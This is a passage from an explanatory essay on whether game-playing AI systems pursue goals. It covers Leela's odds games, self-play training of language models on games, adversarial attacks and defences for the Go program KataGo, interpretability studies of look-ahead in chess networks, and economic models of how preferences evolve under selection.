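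The next step was to train networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes further training on knight-odds games between Leela with Contempt and an engine that imitates strong human play. In an unofficial match at knight odds, with fifteen minutes per player and ten extra seconds per move, the new network beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses (83%). The best earlier score against grandmasters at this handicap and speed was 33%, by another engine, Komodo Dragon, over three matches. The opponents and engines were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training.

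Later odds networks no longer needed Contempt. Their training games included both unfamiliar positions and weaker opponents, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

By March 2026, the handicap had grown, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. With roughly three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. The organiser then allowed an extra second per move, and masters played more than 400 games at that speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead, winning 20–14 despite losing on the first day. Felix Xie had the next best result, a 25–32 loss, and nobody else came close.

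These results are for very fast chess, and the organiser expects Leela to do noticeably worse with each added minute. But the network in this challenge was designed for rook odds, so its training hadn't focused on the handicap it played with.

### What the chess results say about aims

An agent that aimed only to beat opponents like those in its training would exchange queens in the example above. So would an agent that wanted to beat anyone but assumed every opponent was its equal. The two agents would make the same moves until somebody corrected the second agent's assumption about its opponent.

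Contempt does that, and it made the program play better against humans without any retraining, which supports describing the original Leela as playing to win under a false assumption. In the 2026 games, Leela also behaved as an agent should if it prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. Players found it fairly easy to get a draw, because Leela would usually allow a repetition of moves while it was far behind.

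But people wrote the search and typed in the ratings. The program didn't work out from its opponent's moves that it was facing a human. The networks that learned to play odds games have a similar limitation. The dedicated odds network trained only on games in which White was the stronger player, so when Leela gives odds as Black, a special version of the program has to swap the colours before it consults the network. The network has in effect learned that White is the better player, whoever is playing. This fits the second reading, even though the whole program beats opponents it has never met.

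### Language models that play themselves

Language models are trained on text about many games before they play any, so self-play may contribute little to a good result in a new game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker), and a negotiation game about trading resources. Each model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and received a reward only at the end of the game.

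The researchers then tested a model with four billion adjustable numbers in three games that it hadn't trained on. In Snake, players steer around a grid collecting apples. In Pig Dice, they decide when to stop rolling and keep their points. In Truth and Deception, one player tries to mislead the other about a fact. The opponent was always Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Model | Training games (average) | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
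|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 18% | 8% | 0.2% | 50% |
| After self-play | 47% | 32% | 99.8% | 84% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 49% | 25% | 97.6% | 76% |

Self-play appears to have improved the model greatly, even in games it had never played, but a model trained to follow instructions in the usual way, without this self-play, did nearly as well (last row). It averaged 57.6% across all six games, against 59.5% for the self-play model.

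Much of the apparent improvement probably came from learning to make legal moves. Before self-play, the model did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. Its training games at first lasted fewer than two moves on average, although a win at tic-tac-toe takes at least five. By the end of training, they lasted more than nine.

Beating Gemini at Pig Dice is also weak evidence of skill, because Gemini lost nearly every game to any model that could play at all. The model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini, but 1.1% against models trained on the other two games.

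Other comparisons are more favourable to self-play. Liu and colleagues trained a copy of the same starting model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. They then tested both models on harder versions of the training games, such as tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board and Kuhn poker with five cards. The self-play model's average win rate against Gemini fell from 47% to 36%, while the imitator's fell from 39% to 18%. So the self-play model relied less on moves that worked only in the exact games it had practised.

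The researchers also trained models against fixed opponents. One model's win rate against a smaller version of Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5% during training, while the self-play model kept winning about half its games against recent copies of itself. The researchers interpret the rise as exploitation of a fixed opponent's weaknesses. But a model that was improving at the game in general would also win more often against a fixed opponent, and a self-play model would win about half its games whether it improved quickly or slowly.

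Tests outside the games provide a better argument. After training on Kuhn poker, the self-play model averaged 43.4% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 34.0%. Two models that each trained against a different fixed opponent scored 33.4% and 29.6%. This suggests that self-play taught more widely useful reasoning. But working through cases helps with both equations and poker, so the improvement doesn't show what the model was trying to do when it played.

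### More games

Three games may be too few to teach general play. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new zero-sum games, then made hundreds of variants by changing their rules, size or presentation. A small model first learned to imitate a larger one playing these games against itself, then trained by self-play. For comparison, another copy of the small model went through the same two stages with only the three games from SPIRAL and its training method.

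The researchers tested both on 54 variants that neither had trained on. The opponent was an instruction-tuned model of the same size, and each result is the share of best-of-three series that the trained model won:

| Training games | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL's three games | 26.7% | 33.5% |
| GameSmith's games | 39.7% | 42.5% |

The model that trained on more games did better, but it had most of its lead before self-play started. Each figure comes from 702 series, so chance could easily explain a change of two or three points. The gain of 6.8 points from self-play on SPIRAL's games is more convincing.

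The test was also less familiar to the SPIRAL model, which had seen at most the three original games, than to the GameSmith model, which had practised on other variants of them. The SPIRAL model lost a quarter of its games on grids by moving to an occupied cell or by writing for too long. Even the better model lost more than half its series against an ordinary model that hadn't had this training.

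Li and colleagues also ran controls on 13 reasoning tests. The starting model scored 45.5%. Imitating the GameSmith games raised this to 62.5%, compared with 60.6% for SPIRAL's games and 60.8% for the same amount of material on non-game problems. Imitating the moves without the reasoning lowered the score to 28.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from imitating written reasoning of almost any kind, and self-play on the GameSmith games added another 2.4 points.

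Training on a small set of games can also lead to more draws. On SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31% during self-play, because two competent players usually draw at tic-tac-toe. On the larger set of games, draws stayed at 15% or less. If every game ended in a draw, training would stall for the same reason as in disengagement.

In both projects the models became better at unfamiliar games, which suggests they didn't just learn to beat their training opponents. But win rates again don't show whether a model changes its play to suit its opponent. The models' written reasoning gives some evidence on this. In one Kuhn poker game that Liu and colleagues quote, the model writes that its opponent won the previous rounds with the highest card, and so has strong cards or bluffs a lot. It concludes that betting with its own card, the lowest in the deck,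 might exploit the opponent's habit of calling bets.

The plan is bad, because a bet with the lowest card can win only if the opponent folds, and so should be aimed at someone who rarely calls. But it's a mistake one would expect from a weak player who is trying to win, since the model looked for a habit in this opponent and tried to exploit it. A single example can't show how often the model does this, or whether its written reasoning determines its moves.

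## Why can a superhuman program lose to a weak player?

KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by self-play and is much stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that beat KataGo in over 97% of games, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. KataGo, the attacker and the amateurs therefore form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top model has few cycles at such a high level of skill.

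### The rules that matter

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two stones side by side share six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. When two groups surround each other, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured first, so a player who miscounts a big group's liberties can lose the game.

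KataGo combines a network with a search, as AlphaZero does. The number of visits measures how much the program searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits.

### Training the attacker

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an attacker against it, much as Timbers and colleagues trained their exploiters:

1. The attacker starts with a random network and learns only from its own moves.
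2. When the attacker searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. The first opponent is an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker's win rate passes a threshold, the researchers switch to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The third step gives the attacker games it can win from early on, which the chess exploiter may have lacked.

The first attacker found something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained again against the patched program, and the second attacker found a weakness that had nothing to do with passing. These are its results against KataGo without the patch:

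| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker is a clear case of an agent that learned to beat one opponent. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But the weakness is not unique to KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attacker's method by studying its games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also to beat Leela Zero.

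Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed before the game starts. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first human to win a series against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Shin received a two-stone handicap, as 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports of the second game. He apparently won by ordinary play and needed that head start, whereas Pelrine, a much weaker player, could give the bot a head start because he knew the trick.

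### The ring

The attacker lures KataGo into building a large group that closes into a ring, usually around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring or win the race to capture, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The attacker captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

For most of such a game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%, often collapsing only one move before the capture. Searching more helps a little, but the search uses the same network to choose which lines to explore and to estimate who is ahead in them. If the network rates an attack on the ring as harmless, the search barely explores it.

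### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a threatened ring. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. They trained new attackers against each finished defender, because a defence that stops only known attacks is of little use.

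The added positions did not stop new attacks. One attacker, trained with 6% of the computation used to train the defender, beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. Attacks that used a ring also still worked. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that a ring attacker won 65% of games against this network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developers added positions from both attackers to the training, and Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

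The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the improved defender. Defenders quickly learned to beat the attacker they had just faced more than 95% of the time, and the last defender also beat the earlier attackers. But the attacker from the final round, using 26% as much computation as the last defender, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. An attacker from outside the arms race, using less than 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made the defender harder to attack.

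For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo and the other programs that lost to the ring attack used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. The transformer program was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. With twice that many visits, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained version of the original attacker.

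### How cheap is an attack?

Tseng and colleagues propose judging a defence partly by how much computation it takes to train an attacker that beats it, like the exploitability scores that limit an exploiter's budget. Their other criteria are whether the program avoids blunders that a human would avoid, and whether more search overcomes its weaknesses. None of the three defences made KataGo as robust as a human, but all of them increased the computation needed for an attack.

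The percentages can mislead because the defender's computation includes everything it used to learn ordinary Go. Doubling that training would halve the attacker's share even if the attack took exactly as much computation as before. The transformer took 563 days of computing on one standard graphics processor, but its attacker started from the original attacker, which had already taken 2,223 such days. The transformer's defeat therefore shows that rings still work against it, but is poor evidence that an attack from scratch would take little computation.

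In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The defender still struggled because each defence covered little beyond the attack it was trained on.

Nobody seems to have published an attack on KataGo's 2026 networks, so it is unclear whether they can be beaten this way. They include a much stronger network announced on KataGo's training page in April. KataGo has also released its own transformer networks, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. According to the training page, the networks' ratings may be slightly inflated because they play only other KataGo networks. A higher rating is little evidence that a network handles rings better.

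### Rare positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimates that large rings in real danger come up naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A rough calculation shows how little reason training has to deal with them. Suppose they decide one self-play game in a thousand, and that a network which understood rings would win all of those games instead of half. Its overall win rate would rise by

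$$0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$$

or 0.05 percentage points. This is worth about a third of an Elo point, and it would take millions of games to detect. An attacker who can produce a ring in nearly every game turns the same weakness into a 97% win rate.

The first defence supports this explanation, since adding a small number of ring positions stopped the original attacker. But rarity can't fully explain the losses, because by the end of the arms race the defender had met rings in a large share of its games and still lost to slightly different kinds. Humans find these variants about equally easy to handle. Something about how the network learns must have kept it from generalizing from one kind of ring to another.

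### A shortcut for counting liberties

Wu's hypothesis is that KataGo counts liberties in a way that works for groups shaped like a line or a branching tree but fails for a ring. A convolutional network passes information across the board step by step, so it could count by moving from stone to stone and adding each one's liberties to a running total. The count stops at the end of a line, but in a ring it returns to where it started. If the ring has five liberties and nothing marks the starting point, a second lap would give ten, and the network would rate a group in danger of capture as safe.

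There is good evidence that the ring shape matters. Wu found that editing a position to break the ring corrects KataGo's misjudgement, even when the stones inside remain surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The difference in activity was concentrated in a few channels of the 26th layer, and training on ring positions had changed the same channels.

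The transformer is evidence against the idea that convolution is to blame. It doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a transformer could learn to count in the same faulty way. Architecture may still have some effect. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and tested the resulting network on 24 games by the original attacker. The attack's success rate was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. These were known games, though, and the arms race showed that success against a known attack may not last.

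The shortcut also can't explain the attack in which KataGo gives away two stones, since that attack doesn't involve a ring. Rarity might explain it, because the rule about repeated positions almost never affects which move is best.

### Opponents too much alike

Because convolution can't be the only cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An agent whose only opponent shares its strengths and blind spots may never explore certain strategies. If KataGo rates rings as safe, it won't try to capture its opponent's rings. The rings then survive in self-play, which seems to confirm that they were safe.

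Self-play is a plausible cause, but the evidence is mostly indirect, and Ju and colleagues' results even count against it. Both of their networks learned from a million games between strong humans, without any self-play, yet the convolutional one was still fooled by most of the ring games. Threatened rings are rare in human games, and that rarity explains the result better than self-play does.

Training against more varied opponents seems to help in other games. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that agents trained with leagues and PSRO were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. Yet a new exploiter learned to beat every one of them more than half the time. A fair test for Go would train a program as strong as KataGo in a league and then attack it with the same budget.

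### Where perfect play is known

Nobody knows perfect play in Go, so researchers can find KataGo's mistakes only through play that exposes them. In smaller games, a computer can work out the best move in every position. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that two top programs for the board game Awari had seemed almost perfect until researchers solved the game and found that the programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

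Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, made the same comparison for agents trained in the style of AlphaZero. One game was Connect Four. The other was Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below and to the right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The researchers also trained a version that received the solver's best moves as an extra training signal, and had each version play 60 games against itself:

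| Game | Best moves, self-play only | Perfect games | Best moves, with solver's help | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 | 84.9% | 0 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 | 94.8% | 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 | 100% | 60 |

On both Chomp boards, the agents trained only by self-play made a mistake on the first move of every game. They played consistently well only near the end, when few squares were left. The Connect Four figure may slightly understate how well the agent played, because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, which doesn't matter to a player who only wants to win. But in a sample game, the agent repeatedly gave up winning positions.

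On square boards, the self-play agent chose a winning move whenever there was one. These boards have a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answers each move in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa. No such method is known for 9×10 or 10×11 boards. An agent could therefore appear to have mastered Chomp when it had only found a pattern that works on square boards.

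The perfect games on the 10×11 board show that the network could represent the right moves there, and that self-play had failed to find them. But when the researchers started from random positions on that board, the agent with the solver's help found a best move in only 29 of 35, so its skill was still partly limited to the positions it usually reached.

### Misjudgement, or no aim at all?

One diagnosis is that KataGo plays to win but misjudges the position, since it estimates its chance of winning at 99% while it is losing. Its moves fit this diagnosis because they would be reasonable if the estimate were right. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a guide to the attack, describes the program playing elsewhere instead of saving its stones, often with the slightly slack moves that AlphaGo made when it was far ahead. KataGo also loses less often when extra search makes its estimate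 more accurate.

Someone can defend almost any theory about what a player wants by saying the player made a mistake. Here that explanation can be tested, because KataGo outputs its estimated chance of winning before each move, and anyone can compare that estimate with the result.

The competing explanation is that KataGo never had an aim that covers these positions. Its network learned moves and estimates that work in the positions self-play reaches, and its outputs may not serve any purpose elsewhere. The search most resembles an aim, but people wrote it to favour moves with a high estimated chance of winning.

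The estimate may also be accurate for games against another copy of KataGo, but not for games against the attacker. KataGo's network learned to predict the results of games between copies of itself. If neither copy would attack the ring, 99% could be correct for those games. To test this, researchers could take positions from the attacker's games, well before the capture, and let KataGo play both sides. If the side with the ring nearly always won, KataGo's error would be to treat the attacker as another KataGo, as in the second reading.

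To tell whether the network misjudges the ring or lacks an aim, researchers would need to correct its assessment of the ring without teaching it new moves. Retraining can't do this, because it may teach both at once. The test should use the network's own move suggestions, because the search would follow a corrected estimate automatically. Researchers could set the channels in the 26th layer to the values they take when the ring has a gap, then test the network on many kinds of ring it was not trained on.

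If KataGo was playing to win but had misjudged the positions, it should now suggest saving the ring when the game depends on it and giving the ring up when it can gain more elsewhere. If the estimate changed but the moves didn't, or if the network defended every ring even when doing so lost the game, there would be little reason to say that it had been trying to win in those positions.

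## Does the network contain a goal, or only heuristics?

Researchers have tested chess networks in the way suggested for KataGo, by changing a network's internal activity and seeing which move it then picks. These tests can show how a network arrives at a move, which its results against opponents can't.

Suppose White can win by sacrificing a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A network could find the sacrifice with a learned rule, such as "a knight sacrifice near an exposed king usually works", that involves no information about the mate. Or it could compute that the rook will give mate and choose the sacrifice for that reason. Only the second would be evidence of goal pursuit inside the network, because a representation of a future outcome would be causing the present move. The representation has to affect the choice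 of move, since the network might compute that mate is coming and then not use the result.

### Reading concepts out of AlphaZero

Probing is a way to find out what a network represents:

1. Collect many positions and label each one with a fact, such as whether the opponent threatens mate.
2. Run the network on each position and record the numbers it computes in one layer, called activations.
3. Train a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to predict the label from the activations.
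4. Test the formula on new positions, and compare it with a control, such as the same kind of formula trained on a network with random settings.

The formula has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the fact for itself from the positions of the pieces.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's chess network at many points during a million training steps and tested which human concepts best predicted its estimate of who was winning. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to matter at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. The values of the individual pieces approached textbook values after 128,000 steps. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik described a similar order after looking at games between the saved versions, before he saw these measurements.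 He judged that the version from 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged material, and the one from 32,000 steps because it misjudged attacks on the king.

AlphaZero must have picked up these concepts from self-play, but most of them describe the current position, and a good set of heuristics would need them too. The probe for whether the opponent threatened mate is more relevant. Its accuracy rose from layer to layer, which McGrath and colleagues interpret as at least one move of look-ahead inside the network.

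They also warn that a probe shows only a correlation. For example, in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), the middle layers of a language model trained on a board game contained a pattern related to the turn, but pushing the activations along that pattern didn't change the model's output.

### Replacing activations

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a particular place:

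1. Run the network on a position and note the probability it gives the best move.
2. Change one detail of the position, such as removing a piece, so that a different move becomes best. Run the network again and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original position once more, but overwrite the activations in one place with the saved ones.
4. If the probability of the best move falls, that place held information the network needed.

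*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) applied activation patching to a Leela network run without search. The network is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. They changed each position in a way that strongly affected the stronger network's move but had little effect on the weaker one's, since a simple heuristic should mostly miss such a change.

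Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook's mate on h4 is the third move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target square, the most influential of the other squares averaged only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%. The network was therefore using information stored on a square that matters mainly because of a later move.

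Jenner and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between squares. One head often carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting that link lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers used these heads to block information about what the piece would do after its third move. The log-odds then fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. This result is the study's closest to the evidence described above, because what the later move would achieve affected the choice of the first move.

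A probe could also identify the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a randomly set network.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar effects for the fifth move and weak signs of them for the seventh. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which the network was nearly evenly split between two good first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. We would expect this if the network compares moves by what they lead to.

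However, the effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle. They were strongest when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. The head identified by Jenner and colleagues mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head mattered more in other lines. So the network may have several specialised mechanisms instead of one general planner, and Cruz can't rule out that they are a sophisticated form of pattern matching.

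In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced whole chains of computation in a newer Leela network. They split its activations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight is here", and switched features off one at a time to see which affected a given move. The network's top two moves in a position shared only about 7% of their most influential features, so it evaluates rival moves largely separately. In a position with the same knight sacrifice and rook mate, features for the rook's attack from h4 contributed to choosing the knight move.

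In another position, White could give mate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture that did not mate. Removing a white pawn that had nothing to do with the mate raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving that pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%.

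A preference for winning can't explain why that pawn should matter. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn made White's position look secure and so favoured cautious moves. Their evidence for the intermediate steps is weaker, since some of their changes shifted the probabilities by only two to four percentage points. Such failures are rare. The network solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles, and still solved 70.7% when the mate was five moves deep.

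### When caution overrides look-ahead

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found cases where the two kinds of computation conflict. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues, and read off the move it would pick if the remaining layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the final output.

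Look-ahead still operated in the puzzles the network failed to solve. Patching and probing gave similar results to those in solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. Late layers also put more weight on the player's own safety than earlier ones.

To test whether this caution was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led it to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, while random shifts of the same size helped much less.

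Heuristics and look-ahead can therefore coexist in one network, and even favour different moves in the same position. Based on look-ahead alone, an observer would expect the network to play the sacrifice in these puzzles, but it plays the quiet move, as a general habit of caution would predict. The observer needs both to predict its behaviour. This supports the reading that the network has a mix of heuristics, provided the mix can include some real calculation.

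In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose, so one could still describe it as an overcautious player that wants to win. But it produces those estimates only when given the two later positions. The search compares such estimates, while the network picks a move without comparing them.

### The aim written into the search

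Leela normally plays with a search, which decides at each step which move to explore further. It picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability the network gives move $a$, $N(a)$ is how often the search has explored it, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ is a setting. $Q(a)$ is the estimated chance of winning minus the estimated chance of losing, averaged over the positions explored after the move.

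Suppose the network gives a quiet move 50% and a winning sacrifice 16%. The search has explored the quiet move nine times, with $Q = 0.3$, and the sacrifice once, with $Q = 0.9$. With Leela's default of $c = 1.745$, the two scores are

$$0.3 + 1.745(0.5)\frac{\sqrt{10}}{10} \approx 0.58 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 + 1.745(0.16)\frac{\sqrt{10}}{2} \approx 1.34$$

The search goes back to the sacrifice, and will keep doing so while its estimated value stays high. The program ends up playing the move it has explored most. Sandmann and colleagues measured how quickly this corrects the network on the forgotten puzzles:

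| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The complete program thus behaves much more like something trying to win than the network alone does. But people wrote the search that accounts for this difference, including the rule that prefers wins to losses. The search also can't fix an estimate that stays wrong along every line it explores, as KataGo's trouble with rings shows.

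The search also shapes what the network learns, since Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, is trained on the moves the search favors. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, observed this in an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They set up positions that a player could win only by using a standard pattern, such as two pieces that can connect in either of two ways. During training, the program with search began to pass these tests before the network alone did.

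Jenner and colleagues note that Leela's developers trained the network they studied on search results from an earlier network, so its look-ahead may be a compressed copy of that search. The Capture the Flag agents and the simulated wrestlers had no search to imitate, so the chess results are weak evidence that such agents look ahead too.

The network's caution in the forgotten puzzles is probably a habit carried over from training, where it works in most positions. The caution doesn't come from the search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training version of the search on these puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the network would have learned to play the winning move if these positions had come up in training.

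### What the puzzles leave open

Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of 900,000 puzzles, selecting those that had a single best line and that the network had solved. This selection makes look-ahead easier to detect, but the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, where several moves may be about equally good. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker in the other 17%. The horizon is also short, since the seventh move is only the player's fourth turn and a chess game usually lasts for dozens of turns.

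These puzzles also cannot distinguish an agent that pursues winning in general from one that only plays to beat its training opponents. In the example, Black has to capture the knight, so White's best move is the same against a beginner, a grandmaster or another copy of Leela.

A better test would use positions in which the best move depends on the opponent. Suppose a trap wins against players who grab an undefended pawn and loses against those who leave it alone. Researchers could show the network the same position after different earlier moves, some typical of players who grab pawns and some not, and then patch the activations at the square of the expected reply. If both the reply the network represents and its own move changed with the opponent, that would be evidence of a goal to beat whoever it is playing. If it always represented the reply its training opponents would have made, its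 look-ahead would only serve to beat those opponents.

This test wouldn't work on the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The original version receives the seven previous positions along with the current one, but they retrained it to use only the current one, to make patching easier. The retrained network has no information about its opponent beyond the position on the board, so for a given position it gives the same move probabilities whoever it is playing.

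## Does selection among rivals favour agents that want the score itself?

One can ask which goals training tends to produce instead of looking for a goal inside a finished network. When rivals can see what an agent wants, selection by score often fails to favour agents that want the score. Economists have spent decades studying the argument that such agents should do best and take over because agents survive by their scores.

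*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) distinguishes between a player's preferences and the game's payoffs, which the argument conflates. Each player chooses whatever best satisfies its own preferences, which may differ from the payoffs, but the payoffs determine which preferences spread. Here the payoffs are the score, and the preferences are what the agent wants.

### Two firms that know each other's preferences

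Suppose two firms sell the same product. If one produces $q$ and the other $q'$, the price is $1 - q - q'$. Production costs nothing, so the first firm's profit is $q(1 - q - q')$. Profit decides which firms survive, but each firm also values its own output with weight $t$, so it maximises

$$q(1 - q - q') + tq$$

A firm with $t = 0$ wants only profit, and one with a positive $t$ also wants to be big. Its best output is $q = (1 + t - q')/2$. If the rival has weight $t'$ and each firm knows the other's weight, solving the two firms' equations together gives

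$$q = \frac{1 + 2t - t'}{3}, \qquad \text{profit} = \frac{(1 + 2t - t')(1 - t - t')}{9}$$

These are the profits for two kinds of firm:

| | Rival has $t = 0$ | Rival has $t = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm with $t = 0$** | 0.111 | 0.071 |
| **Firm with $t = 0.2$** | 0.124 | 0.080 |

The firm that wants size as well as profit makes more profit than the firm that wants only profit, whichever rival it meets. Against a rival that puts weight $t'$ on size, the most profitable weight is $(1 - t')/4$, which equals $t'$ only at 0.2. Selection therefore leads to a population in which every firm has a weight of 0.2 and earns 0.08, although each would earn 0.111 if they all wanted only profit.

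The advantage comes from the rival's reaction. When a firm is known to like output, its rival expects it to produce a lot and cuts back, which keeps the price up. Starting from $t = 0$, the firm is already producing the most profitable amount, so producing slightly more barely lowers its profit, while the rival's cut clearly raises it.

This holds beyond the example. In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player. That distortion survives under any process in which higher-scoring types spread faster. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, the same researchers track how the whole distribution of preferences changes, which they consider necessary for making predictions.

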